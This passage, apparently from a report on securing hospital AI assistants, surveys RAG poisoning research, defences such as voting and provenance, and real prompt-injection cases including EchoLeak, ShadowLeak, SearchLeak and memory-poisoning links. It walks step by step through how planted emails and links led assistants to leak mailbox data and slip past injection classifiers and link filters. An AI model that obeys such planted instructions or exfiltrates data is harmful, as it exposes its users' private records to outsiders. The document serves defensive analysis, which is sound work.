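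The low figures for earlier attacks are therefore a fair estimate of what someone copying a published method would achieve, but they understate the risk from an attacker who prepares for the target.

The number of true documents matters more than the wording of the question. Zhang, Xin and colleagues tested 13 attacks on five standard collections, and then on versions to which they had added more texts containing the correct answers. The success rates on one collection, Natural Questions, fell sharply:

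| Attack | Standard collection | With more correct texts |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 89% | 14% |
| CorruptRAG, fluent prose | 88% | 50% |
| Planted text that makes the system refuse to answer | 85% | 3% |

The paper's list of findings says that the template version of CorruptRAG still works well with more correct texts, but its results show this for the fluent version.

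The attack in the last row of the table targets availability. A hospital assistant that answers "I don't know" to every question about warfarin is a nuisance, but doctors will go back to the guideline. Hu and colleagues also tried to change the opinions in a system's answers instead of the facts, and raised the share of negative answers to controversial questions from 6% to 60%.

Retrieving more documents is not enough by itself to protect a system's answers. Zhurekbay and colleagues had the model read the DenialRAG text together with up to 19 genuine passages, and the attack succeeded on 83% to 93% of the questions regardless of the number of passages. The protection seems to come from several passages that each state the correct answer, and genuine passages about the same topic may not contain it.

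A hospital may have few documents that repeat the same information. It is good practice to keep one official version of each guideline so that staff do not find conflicting copies, and Mrs Adler's allergy may appear in only one letter. In this respect, the hospital's knowledge base is more like the standard collections than the expanded ones.

### How the system reads its documents

Korn tested whether the design of the retrieval system changes the result. He planted one text per question for 921 questions, chosen so that an ordinary search returned a document with the correct answer among the top ten. All four designs used GPT-5-mini. One attack used a plain false passage of the kind that an outdated document might contain, and the other used CorruptRAG in fluent prose. The attack columns count only the questions that a design answered correctly without an attack:

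| Design | Correct without an attack | Success of the plain false passage | Success of CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| One search, one answer | 92.0% | 30.7% | 81.9% |
| An agent that can search repeatedly | 92.4% | 9.4% | 43.8% |
| A model that writes small programs to compare about 2,600 passages | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |
| Ten copies of the model that read one passage each and debate | 56.6% | 28.0% | 45.5% |

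The differences are larger than the effect of many dedicated defences, but they come with drawbacks. The median answer took 6.4 seconds with one search, 11.0 with the agent and 79.5 with the program-writing model. The debate gave no definite answer to 41.4% of questions even without poisoning. Korn warns that his version of the debate differs from the original, which performed better in its inventors' tests.

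He also can't say why the program-writing model did best. It may compare sources more carefully, or the planted text may carry less weight as one passage in about 2,600 than as one in ten.

The experiment shows how much each of the two conditions matters. With one search, CorruptRAG's success rate over all 921 questions was 50.2 percentage points higher than the plain passage's. The search returned the CorruptRAG text almost every time but the plain passage for only 61.5% of the questions. On the questions for which it returned both, CorruptRAG still led by 32.2 points. Korn attributes that lead to CorruptRAG's wording and the other 18.0 points to its being retrieved more often. For the agent, the wording accounted for 30.2 of 34.5 points. A better search would therefore not have removed most of the advantage.

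Repeated searching can also make a wrong answer more convincing. When planted text fooled the agent, 63% of its answers repeated the text's language about outdated or incorrect sources, compared with 34% after a single search. A doctor reading such an answer would also see a reason to distrust the correct one.

Korn found that questions with short factual answers were the most likely to be vulnerable in all four designs, while questions with longer answers in several parts were less vulnerable. Many of the questions a doctor asks an assistant have very short answers, such as a dose or a yes or no.

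### When the knowledge base holds rules

Each of the attacks described so far plants a false answer to one question, but a planted rule can affect many questions because a system may consult its rules whenever it decides what to do.

Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework*, studied a simulated military system in which a language model directs three drones, two ground vehicles and a robot that guard a set of gates. Its knowledge base holds 60 rules covering workflow, rules of engagement and each machine's capabilities. For every command, the software retrieves the three closest rules and gives them to the model.

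The attacker can add rules and knows the embedding model, but does not know which commands the operators will give. The researchers wrote rules whose embeddings lie close to the average embedding of the commands they expected, so that one rule would rank high for nearly all of them. A single planted rule, which sent every machine to the same gate, reached the model for 17 of 20 test commands. With five planted rules, an average of 2.65 of the three retrieved rules were the attacker's.

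The margins were small. For the command to secure all the gates, the planted rule scored 0.8436, and the next two rules, both genuine, scored 0.8315 and 0.8215. In a small rule base where every rule mentions the same gates and vehicles, the scores are close together, so a slight advantage is enough to rank a planted rule first.

The study tests only the retrieval condition, since it counts an attack as successful when a planted rule reaches the model, and it was run entirely in a simulator. It is still a useful warning for a hospital that stores rules about whom to call when a blood test is abnormal. A false rule of this kind could delay treatment on every ward, whereas a false fact about warfarin harms only patients taking the drug.

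Solanki and colleagues also built a filter for such rule bases. One part learns a boundary around the genuine rules and flags anything outside it. The other part flags rules that are about equally close to all three categories, since a rule written to match every command does not clearly belong to any of them. The filter found all 24 planted rules without flagging a genuine one and added 7 milliseconds per command.

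This perfect score is weak evidence that the filter works. The researchers set the second part's threshold halfway across the gap they had seen between the genuine rules and their own planted ones, then tested the filter on the same rules. They have not yet tested it against an attacker who writes a rule that fits neatly into one category. The filter also permanently deletes whatever it flags, so a false alarm in a hospital could remove a genuine safety rule.

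### Checking the retrieved passages

Other defences work after the search and before the answer. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five of them against all five single-document attacks on six models. The table gives the success rate of CorruptRAG on Natural Questions for three of the models:

| Defence | Mistral-7B | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 83% | 82% |
| Reword the question before searching | 72% | 76% | 79% |
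| Tell the model to be sceptical of its documents (InstructRAG) | 74% | 24% | 20% |
| Group the passages and filter out suspicious ones (TrustRAG) | 70% | 62% | 72% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote (RobustRAG) | 16% | 15% | 20% |
| Reconcile the passages with the model's own knowledge (AstuteRAG) | 51% | 66% | 4% |

Rewording the question does little to stop the attack, since a text about warfarin and ibuprofen stays relevant however the doctor phrases the question. When Hu and colleagues reworded both the question and the retrieved passages, the success rate of their attack fell from 88% to 73%. Reordering the passages with a reranker instead left the success rate at 78%.

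Telling the model to be sceptical takes almost no effort and worked well on the two GPT models, but it barely helped Mistral-7B, a small open model of the kind a hospital might run on its own computers.

TrustRAG checks for groups of suspiciously similar passages and for conflicts with the model's internal knowledge. Grouping makes sense against five near-copies of the same false claim, but a single planted text has no copies to be grouped with, which probably explains why the defence helped so little here. It did better against DenialRAG, whose success rate on GPT-5.2 fell from 69% to 36%. Similar passages can also be genuine, as when five departments copy the same guideline.

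Filters that look for strange language have a similar problem. Some older attacks produce garbled text that language models predict very poorly, but the texts from Hu and colleagues' generator were more predictable than the genuine Harry Potter material. Korn reports that a filter of this type had no effect on CorruptRAG in the benchmark.

AstuteRAG's results vary most between models, from 4% on GPT-5.2 to 66% on GPT-5-mini. The test also favours AstuteRAG, because the questions come from Wikipedia and a large model may already have learned many of the answers. A model can't have learned a private fact such as the dose Mrs Adler's doctor prescribed yesterday, so the defence has little to compare the documents with.

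Voting gave the most consistent protection. In its simplest form, the model answers once for each passage without seeing the others, and the software returns the most common answer. The correct answer wins if more true passages state it than planted passages contradict it. In the warfarin example with one planted text, suppose the interaction list, the guideline and the leaflet all advise against ibuprofen and the clinic protocol does not mention it. The correct answer wins by three votes to one. With five planted texts, the search returns four of them and one true document, so the attacker wins by four to one. If only one document in the hospital contains the answer, a single planted text can produce a tie.

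RobustRAG was weaker on HotpotQA, a collection of questions that often require facts from two documents. CorruptRAG still succeeded 29% to 37% of the time there on the three models in the table. Voting has trouble with such questions even without an attack. For example, answering "Can Mrs Adler take ibuprofen?" requires both her letter, which says that she takes warfarin, and the guideline, which says that patients on warfarin should avoid ibuprofen. A system that reads the two documents separately may not answer at all.

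Attackers can also exploit the need to combine documents. *InceptionRAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits a false claim across two documents that each look harmless, so that the model draws the false conclusion itself when it reads both. Against a filter that looks for passages receiving unusual attention inside the model, this attack succeeded on 72.3% of questions, compared with at most 16.7% for earlier attacks. Larger models, which reason better, were more vulnerable. Keeping the documents apart while the model reads them made the attack less effective, but it brings back the problem with Mrs Adler's question.

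A hospital might therefore use voting to answer general questions that several documents cover, and let the model combine documents only when they come from a source the hospital closely controls. None of these studies tested such a mixed system.

Voting also multiplies the number of model calls, and TrustRAG needs extra calls too. Zhurekbay and colleagues did not measure how often the defended systems still answered correctly when there was no attack. This is a serious gap, because a system that refused every question would get the best possible score, 0%, in their table.

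### Controlling what enters the knowledge base

The defences in the table all begin after the planted text is in the knowledge base. The alternative is to control what gets in and record where it came from. The studies above contain no measurements of how well this works, so the case for it is that all the attacks require someone to add or change a text.

Source provenance is a record, kept with each chunk, of who wrote the document, which system it came from, when it last changed and who approved it. For a question about doses, the search could use this record to consider only chunks that the pharmacy has approved, which would exclude a false guideline in a shared folder however high its similarity score. The record has to come from the storage system, since an attacker can write "approved by the pharmacy" in the text itself.

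Provenance checks fail when an attacker has compromised a trusted source. Documents planted through a pharmacist's stolen account, or through an approved website altered before the hospital imports it, have a perfect provenance record. The checks also exclude useful material, such as a ward's own notes on how it handles a rare condition, which may be correct but lack formal approval.

A system with a small rule base can check the provenance of its rules almost exactly. For scoring, the simulation by Solanki and colleagues identified planted rules by checking whether each retrieved rule appeared in a verified copy of the knowledge base. A hospital with a signed list of 60 rules could run the same check before every answer instead of using embeddings to guess which rules look odd. The procedure for changing the list would then be the weak point.

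A person or a program can review new documents before the system indexes them. A reviewer who knows the subject may notice that a text contradicts the current guideline, which is a better sign of poisoning than unnatural wording. But a planted text can be one sentence of about 30 words in a 40-page protocol, and a reviewer may not read every line.

Reviewers should also check the extracted text that the software will index. Hu and colleagues built a personal web page with planted text that was in the source code but invisible to visitors, as a way for website owners to stop others from using their content. A retrieval system that copied the page could then answer only 2 of 40 questions about the page's owner. Someone who approved the page by looking at it in a browser would have missed the hidden text.

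Review takes time, and the delay is sometimes dangerous too. If a drug regulator warns of a contaminated batch on Friday evening and the review queue reopens on Monday, the assistant will give outdated advice all weekend. Hospitals could publish urgent notices immediately from a few named sources and review everything else first, but the accounts of those sources would then be the most valuable ones for an attacker to steal.

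## Cases of RAG poisoning in real products

Researchers measured the laboratory success rates on systems they set up themselves. In commercial products, researchers have used planted emails to make two assistants leak data, and one company left its knowledge base open to outsiders. Website owners and marketers have also tried to plant instructions in other people's assistants. The table sorts these cases by effect and by kind of evidence, because a successful demonstration is not evidence that anyone lost data.

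| Case | What the planted content did or could do | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025 | Send internal data to an outsider | Researchers' demonstration, since fixed |
| ShadowLeak, ChatGPT's Deep Research, 2025 | Send mailbox data to an outsider | Researchers' demonstration, since fixed |
| CVE-2026-57476, Deloitte AI Assist for Customer, 2026 | Let outsiders read and add documents | Exposed weakness, since closed |
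| Web pages with hidden instructions, 2025–2026 | Promote a business, steal data or delete files | Observed attempts, effect not measured |
| Links that write to an assistant's memory, 2026 | Make an assistant favour a company | Observed abuse, effect varied |

### EchoLeak: an email that made Copilot leak files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions by retrieving from the user's emails, files and chats, so anyone who can email the user can add a document to its knowledge base. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that researchers at the startup Aim Security spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot to look for a flaw of this kind. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, a case study of what they found, describe an attack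 that runs roughly like this:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that looks like ordinary business text but contains instructions meant for Copilot. It has no malware attached, so the mail system delivers it.
2. The email sits in the mailbox. The employee does not have to open it.
3. The employee later asks Copilot about something else, such as the state of a project. The search returns the attacker's email along with internal documents.
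4. The model acts on the hidden instructions. It picks out sensitive details from the text in front of it and writes them into a web address in its reply.
5. The program that displays the reply requests that address automatically, as it would to load a picture. The attacker's server receives the request and, with it, the data.

Copilot also left the email out of its answer, so the employee had no visible sign of where the instructions came from. The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards: a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links from replies, and a rule that limits which sites a reply can load content from.

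EchoLeak, which the researchers call a "zero-click" attack, doesn't require the employee to click on anything in the attacker's email, but it may require them to use Copilot. Goldman describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background. Reddy and Gujral assume that the employee uses Copilot at least occasionally, so on their account an employee who never used it would have been safe.

Permission-aware retrieval limited the leak to data that one employee could open but could not stop it, because the outside attacker used that employee's access.

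The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public catalogue of software flaws. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a page in a vulnerability tracker, gives it severity scores of 9.3 (critical) and 7.5 (high) out of 10. Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), which reproduces the entry's history, lists the 9.3 and names Microsoft as the company that registered the flaw. Both scores are for an attack that is easy to carry out over the network, needs no account or user action, and causes a high loss of confidentiality. The 9.3 is higher because it also counts damage beyond the vulnerable component and the attacker's ability to alter some data.

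Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft attempted a fix in April, found further problems in May and then fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Both companies made the flaw public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that the delay was very long for a flaw of this kind, partly because Microsoft needed time to find the right teams and explain the problem to them.

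Nobody has reported a victim of EchoLeak. Microsoft told Goldman that the fix came before the flaw affected any customers, and the history reproduced by Genevois Informatique lists exploitation as "none" on the day of publication. Microsoft runs the service and is best placed to look for signs of an attack, but it has an interest in finding none. The evidence is good enough to classify EchoLeak as a demonstration.

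Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks that had already appeared in a dozen products. In those attacks, the data escapes when the user clicks a link in the reply; EchoLeak was new because it needed no click. Reddy and Gujral understate this history when they describe earlier attacks of this type as largely theoretical.

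### ShadowLeak: data sent from the provider's servers

ChatGPT's Deep Research is an agent that carries out a series of steps by itself to research a question and write a report. OpenAI launched it in February 2025, and users can connect it to outside accounts such as Gmail. According to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*, three researchers at the security firm Radware sent a test mailbox an email containing instructions that a human reader would not notice. When the user asked Deep Research to go through the inbox, the agent read the email, looked up an employee's full name and address in other messages, and opened a web address belonging to the attacker that included both.

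The attack started much like EchoLeak, but while the program showing Copilot's reply made the request in that case, Deep Research opened the address itself, from OpenAI's computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft* calls this service-side exfiltration. If a hospital's staff had connected their mailboxes, the stolen details would have gone from OpenAI's cloud to the attacker without crossing the hospital's network. A filter on the agent's written report would not have helped either, because the data left during the research and did not have to appear in the report.

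Radware reported the flaw to OpenAI on 18 June 2025. OpenAI said by early August that it had fixed the flaw and marked the report as resolved on 3 September. Radware published its findings on 18 September, and a spokesperson said the company had not seen anyone exploit the flaw. This is limited reassurance, because Radware's researchers consider such an attack nearly impossible for a business customer to detect. OpenAI's server logs would be much better evidence, but its statement to The Record dealt with its safeguards in general.

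The demonstration covered only Gmail. The researchers expect the same approach to work through connections to Google Drive, Dropbox and SharePoint, where the loss could include contracts or customer records. The design makes this a reasonable inference, since all of these connections feed text into the same agent.

### A Deloitte knowledge base open to outsiders

An attacker usually has to send an email, edit a shared page or compromise an account to plant a document, but Deloitte AI Assist for Customer required none of these. MITRE's *Deloitte AI Assist for Customer unauthenticated RAG corpus read and write* (2026), the official entry for CVE-2026-57476, describes internet-facing interfaces that accepted requests without a login. Someone who knew certain additional parameters could use these interfaces to read from the system's RAG corpus, meaning its knowledge base, or add content to it.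 INCIBE's *CVE-2026-57476* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, classifies the cause as missing authentication for a critical function.

This is an old kind of mistake, and exploiting it requires no skill with language models. In a retrieval system, it lets an attacker steal documents directly from the corpus without querying the assistant. It also lets an attacker add documents to the corpus, which makes RAG poisoning possible.

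Deloitte restricted network access and began requiring a login on 25 March 2026. Karim El Labban of the firm Zero Tolerance is credited with discovering the flaw. It became public on 18 May, and the official entry followed on 10 July. The entry lists all versions before the fix as affected and marks exploitation as "none", but it does not show how long the interfaces had been open.

The severity scores are moderate, at 4.8 under version 3.1 of the scoring system and 6.3 under version 4.0. Both are based on low ratings for the possible loss of confidentiality and integrity. Those ratings may be right, since the entry does not describe the documents in the corpus, which may have been harmless. But they describe the immediate effect on the software, and a false document does its damage later, when somebody acts on an answer. A score of 4.8 therefore does not mean that write access to a hospital's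 dosage guidelines would be a minor problem.

Write access also does not guarantee influence over answers. *CVE-2026-57475*, in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), covers a related flaw in the same product that let outsiders make limited additions to the configuration. Those additions had no effect because the system did not use them. For the knowledge base, the official entry confirms only that outsiders could add content, not that a planted text ever reached the model or changed an answer.

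### Web pages written for AI readers

Assistants that search the web have a knowledge base that anyone can extend by publishing a page. A website owner could therefore hide instructions in a page to try to make an assistant recommend the owner's product. Google looked for such pages in Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages. Its results, published on 23 April 2026, are the source of the widely repeated figure of a 32% rise in malicious injected content.

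The search had three stages. Software picked out pages with phrases typical of injected instructions, Google's Gemini model judged whether each phrase fit the page, and people checked what was left. The last two stages were necessary because most of the phrases appeared in research papers, teaching material and security articles about prompt injection. A hospital that scans its own knowledge base for such phrases will probably also flag its security training slides.

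Some of the remaining instructions were pranks, such as making an assistant change its tone. Some asked assistants to include useful context when summarizing the page. Others tried to make assistants promote the site's business over its competitors, and at least one seemed to come from an automated marketing tool. A few sites tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. Google found only a few attempts to steal data, and several to delete the files of anyone whose assistant read the page.

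The 32% is the relative increase in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's post uses "malicious" in its headings only for data theft and destruction, so the figure apparently excludes hidden advertising, which is the part most likely to produce biased answers. The post also gives no underlying counts, so the increase could be from 50 pages to 66 or from 5,000 to 6,600, which would justify very different levels of concern.

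Google describes most of the malicious examples as experiments or pranks by individual site owners. It found no significant use of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025, and concludes that attackers have not yet adopted them at scale. The scan could have missed some attacks, because Common Crawl leaves out most social media and the first stage recognises only familiar phrases. Google expects such attacks to become more common and more sophisticated. This is plausible as assistants gain the ability to do more than write text, though Google also sells security services.

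The scan is good evidence that people are trying to influence AI answers through planted web pages. It counted pages but did not test whether any assistant obeyed them, so it does not show how often these attempts succeed.

### Companies that plant notes in an assistant's memory

In February 2026, Microsoft reported what it calls "AI Recommendation Poisoning". The companies it caught used links rather than planted web pages. Many assistants accept a web address that already contains a prompt, and a company can put such an address behind a "Summarize with AI" button on its website. A reader who clicks the button gets the summary, but the prompt also contains an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it in future. If the assistant saves this to its memory, the instruction can affect later conversations unrelated to the page.

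Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found about 50 different prompts of this kind in links sent by email. They came from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance, law and health, and one of them sold security products. All were real businesses, and none appeared to be criminal. Free tools and website plugins generate the links. In a hospital, the most likely source would be a supplier whose button makes a doctor's AI assistant treat the supplier's website as an authority on a drug.

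These are cases of observed abuse, but Microsoft counted links and did not measure whether they altered recommendations. The effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. Its examples of harm, such as a small business losing its reserves on a poisoned investment tip, are hypothetical.

An assistant's memory is a knowledge base, but if the software adds saved notes to every conversation, a planted note reaches the model without having to be retrieved by a search, as a planted document would. Users may also have good reason to trust the memory, since it is supposed to contain their own preferences. Microsoft points out that few users would think to check it, although most assistants have a settings page where they can read and delete saved notes.

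In *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), David Kasabji of the security firm Conscia explains that the effect of an injected prompt usually disappears when the conversation ends, while a planted memory can resurface weeks later in a conversation the attacker has nothing to do with. This distinction is useful for chatbots but less clear-cut for retrieval systems, because an email like the one in EchoLeak also stays in the mailbox, and the assistant can retrieve it again until somebody deletes it.

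There is little public evidence that criminals use memory poisoning. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) sorts reported attacks into controlled experiments, observations of real systems, confirmed incidents and hypotheses. He treats memories and RAG stores as places where an attacker could leave a dormant instruction, for example one that makes agents delete files and backups when a certain email arrives. Researchers have made the individual steps of such an attack work in experiments, often with high success rates. In the evidence he reviewed up to 5 August 2026, Matsuoka found no public case in which the whole sequence took place, and he does not count separately demonstrated steps as an observation of the whole sequence.

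### Separating outside text from private data

Filters that look for hidden instructions are worth having, but EchoLeak got past one. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that indirect prompt injection is not a problem you "solve" and move on from. The more dependable defences limit what can happen after the model follows a planted instruction, as it sometimes will.

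Willison's rule is that a system is in danger when it combines access to private data, exposure to text that an attacker can write, and a way to send data out. Both leaks needed all three, so removing any one would have stopped the theft.

The second condition is the hardest to remove. Gruss told Goldman that agents' basic flaw is processing trusted and untrusted data in the same "thought process". For Copilot, Reddy and Gujral recommend never placing emails from outside senders in the same prompt as internal documents. They suggest putting special labels around outside text and instructing the model to treat the text between them as having no authority. They think a hard separation could have blocked EchoLeak, but they did not test this.

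Separate prompts protect private data better than labels do. A label works only if the model follows it, so it can fail like any other instruction. If the software never puts untrusted text and private data in the same prompt, the model has no private data to leak, even if it follows an injected instruction.

Separate prompts also make the assistant less useful. If an outside clinic emails a letter about Mrs Adler and a doctor asks whether it conflicts with her hospital record, the assistant has to compare the two. One compromise is to have a model without access to any records read the letter and fill in a short form with a medicine from the pharmacy's list, a dose and a date. The software checks the form and passes on only those values. A medicine chosen from a fixed list can't carry a hidden instruction, though it can still be the wrong medicine. This works well for routine letters but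 badly for letters whose contents don't fit the form.

The software also has to know which text comes from outside. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) lists emails, documents and calendar invitations as possible carriers of prompt injections. A mailbox contains both private messages and messages from strangers, so treating it as a single trusted source would not have helped against ShadowLeak. The software has to separate messages by sender, using the mail system's record.

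Separating untrusted text from the user's instructions helps little against the memory links that Microsoft found, because they put the planted text in the user's own input box as if the user had typed it. The assistant could better defend against them by showing the user each note before saving it and recording where the note came from. A doctor who only wanted a summary might then notice that the note tells the assistant to trust a drug supplier.

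### Least privilege and limits on where data can go

Least privilege means giving a system only the access it needs for the task. Copilot could search everything the employee could open, whatever the question. An assistant that summarises the morning's email does not need to search psychiatric letters, even if the doctor who asked is allowed to read them. A hospital could grant access for each task and let the doctor widen it when necessary. This doesn't prevent a leak, but it reduces the amount of data that one planted email can reach.

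Matsuoka stresses that the damage from an attack depends on the software around the model. An agent without write access to an archive cannot delete it on an attacker's instruction, and a model on an isolated network cannot send data out even if someone has tampered with its weights.

Limits on outgoing data remove the last of Willison's three conditions. The program that displays replies should not automatically load pictures or other content from outside addresses. An agent that browses the web should open only approved addresses, or ask before it sends anything to a new one. An approved service that forwards requests to other sites can still leak data, and a person who approves requests all day may stop reading them.

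A hospital can block outgoing connections from an assistant it runs itself, but not from an agent on OpenAI's servers. Against an attack like ShadowLeak, the hospital would have to rely on OpenAI, disconnect the mailbox, or switch off web access while the agent reads the mailbox.

Outbound limits don't prevent false answers, because a wrong dose only has to reach the doctor's screen, but they can slow the spread of planted text between assistants. Suppose a hospital has reception assistants and ward assistants that email each other, and each one that picks up a planted instruction passes it on, on average, to 0.5 others of its own kind and 0.6 of the other kind (the figures are invented). Within either group alone, the instruction would die out, because each copy produces only 0.5 new copies. Across both groups, each copy produces 1.1 new copies, so the instruction keeps spreading.

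Matsuoka works through a similar example in which the combined figure is 1.092. Controls on outside communication and on what the agents store permanently reduce it to 0.381. The inputs are assumptions, so these numbers illustrate how the controls work but do not predict how an outbreak would go.

Deleting the email that started the attack does not remove the instruction if an assistant has already copied it into its memory. Matsuoka also warns that an ordinary restore from backup can bring a planted instruction back. A hospital therefore needs a list of every place its assistants store text, including memories, saved summaries and the vector database, and a record of when each entry arrived, so that it can restore each store to a date before the attack.

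## Why perimeter alerts miss these attacks and what detects them

A hospital can restore its data stores to a date before an attack only if it learns that the attack happened. Its security team would normally expect perimeter controls to raise the alert, but companies that sell AI security often claim they won't. Barlow (2026), in *RAG and ruin*, writes that firewalls are "unlikely to catch this reliably" when an attacker poisons a retrieval system. Her reason is sound, since firewalls inspect traffic and don't judge whether a document is true. But she reports no measurements, and her employer, Intigriti, sells security testing of AI systems. Whether perimeter controls detect an attack depends on both the control and the attack.

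### What reaches each control

| Control | What it checks | Extraction through chat | Inversion of stolen embeddings | RAG poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firewall | Addresses, ports and protocols | A permitted, encrypted connection | The copying of the database, if it crosses the firewall; nothing afterwards | An ordinary email, upload or edit |
| URL filter | Web addresses that staff open | The address of an approved assistant | Nothing, unless the thief uploads the copy to a listed site | The address of a genuine wiki or website |
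| Intrusion detection | Known attack patterns and unusual traffic | Well-formed requests in ordinary language | One large transfer, or many small ones | A document with no malicious code |
| DLP | Sensitive patterns, labels and known content | Answers that may reword the data and may never leave the network | Lists of numbers without names | Nothing, if the only harm is a false answer |
| Central log alerts | Rules applied to events from many systems | Successful logins and requests | A database read by a valid account | An edit by a valid account |

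Encryption only partly explains why perimeter alerts miss these attacks. Some organisations decrypt traffic at the edge of the network to inspect it, but an attacker's question can be one that a doctor could have good reason to ask, such as "Which patients on ward 4 take warfarin?"

Intrusion detection can flag unusual traffic volume, but text takes up little space. At 2 kilobytes per answer, 200 answers come to 400 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo. Copying the vector database is easier to notice. If 40,000 letters give five chunks each, and each chunk's embedding has 1,536 four-byte numbers, the embeddings alone take up about 1.2 gigabytes. A rule about large transfers could catch this, unless the thief copies the database slowly. After copying it, the thief can invert the embeddings on their own computer, which the hospital's controls can't detect.

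Security information and event management (SIEM) software collects logs from many systems and raises an alert when events match a rule. A web server typically logs that a doctor logged in, sent a request and got a reply without an error, and it logs the same entries during extraction. SIEM rules can't check the question or the retrieved chunks unless the assistant's developers send those to the SIEM too.

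### SearchLeak: a harmful link on a genuine Microsoft address

Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes an attack on the part of Microsoft 365 Copilot that searches a company's emails, calendars and files. The victim received a link to Microsoft's own site containing text that Copilot treated as the user's instructions. One click made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and put the results in a reply. Two older kinds of web flaw then let the data out. The browser acted on part of the reply before Microsoft's safeguard neutralised it, and sent a request to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which forwarded it to the attacker's server.

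The hospital's network would have recorded a visit to Microsoft followed by a request to Bing. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* notes that a URL filter checking only the domain would let the link through. SearchLeak needed a click, unlike EchoLeak, and part of its traffic crossed the victim's network, unlike ShadowLeak's.

Varonis states that URL protection tools do not block the link, but it names no product it tested. The claim is a reasonable inference from how such tools judge domains. A filter that reads the whole address could do better, and Varonis advises security teams to look for Copilot search links that contain encoded instructions. That rule would catch a repeat of this attack but would miss a planted email, which contains no such link.

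Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, on its own servers before Varonis published its account on 15 June 2026, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft rated it critical, although its score of 6.5 out of 10 on the standard severity scale counts as medium. According to The Next Web, Microsoft has no evidence that anyone exploited it.

### Tests of DLP on what models write

DLP is the perimeter control most likely to recognise leaked data, and it no longer relies only on pattern rules. *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model* (2026) describes products from Broadcom, Microsoft and Nightfall AI that combine patterns with machine-learning classifiers and cloud analysis. The question is how well these tools work on text written by a model.

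In *PRISM*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran one of the few controlled comparisons. They built 2,000 synthetic tasks in which four language models worked together with access to files containing passwords and access keys. They then ran several scanners on the output, including Presidio, Microsoft's open-source tool for finding personal data, and TruffleHog and detect-secrets, which look for credentials.

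| Defence | Tasks that leaked at least one credential | Leaked credentials per task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 11.52 |
| Presidio | 65.8% | 3.01 |
| TruffleHog | 64.2% | 5.97 |
| detect-secrets | 43.3% | 0.45 |
| PRISM, the researchers' own method | 0.0% | 0.00 |

Although detect-secrets removed 96% of the leaked credentials, 61% of the tasks that would have leaked without it still did. Those tasks usually leaked about one credential, which can be enough for an attacker if it works.

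The paper also reports recall, the share of leaks caught, as 5.4% for Presidio, 7.0% for TruffleHog and 27.9% for detect-secrets. These figures equal the percentage-point drop in tasks that leaked, so they seem to include tasks that never leaked. Among only the tasks that leaked without a defence, the scanners stopped about 8%, 10% and 39%. These rates are still low, but the researchers left every tool on its default settings, and Presidio is mainly meant to find personal data, not keys.

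PRISM did better partly because it monitors the model's token probabilities during writing, which a scanner at the edge of the network does not receive. When a model copies a key, it gives nearly all the probability to a single candidate for each next token, so entropy drops sharply. Ko and colleagues found high entropy before memorised text, which is compatible with this because entropy can be high before the model starts reproducing the text and low once it has started.

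Exact matching can miss leaked data when its format changes slightly. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), a test missed a leaked phone number because the model had added dashes. Similarly, in *CTIGuardian* (2025), Presidio left part of a web domain readable because the model's output had a space in the middle of the domain.

Other evidence suggests that rewording is less of a problem than vendors imply. *PrivDrift* (2026) tested whether models repeat a secret that a user mentioned earlier in a conversation. After standardizing formats, text matching found leaks in 47.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's conversations, and a language model added as a judge found no more. For the other two models, the judge raised the rate by only 0.9 and 1.1 percentage points. Most leaks were therefore nearly verbatim. However, the researchers knew every secret in advance, and a hospital's DLP tool would need a list of patients' details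 to do the same matching. Even then, the list couldn't include every way of expressing a diagnosis.

A language model judge makes different errors. In one case from *SSP-Bench*, a model's final answer replaced all personal details with placeholders, but its visible reasoning contained the real names. The judge assessed only the final answer and passed it, while exact matching caught the names. *AgentLeak* (2026), a benchmark for systems of several models, therefore combines planted markers, pattern matching for structured identifiers and a judge. In calibration on English text, its judge missed 7.4% of leaks and raised false alarms in under 5% of cases.

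Checks on what staff send to a model have produced better results. *PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) used a language model to screen prompts to coding assistants against a written policy. It stopped 355 of 368 sensitive prompts (96.5%) and wrongly stopped 17 of 559 harmless ones (3.0%). The results depended heavily on the screening model. With the same policy, Llama 3.1 8B stopped only 64.1% of sensitive prompts and wrongly stopped 14.7% of harmless ones. Such a tool can prevent a doctor from pasting a letter into an outside chatbot, but it does not inspect the answers of the hospital's own assistant.

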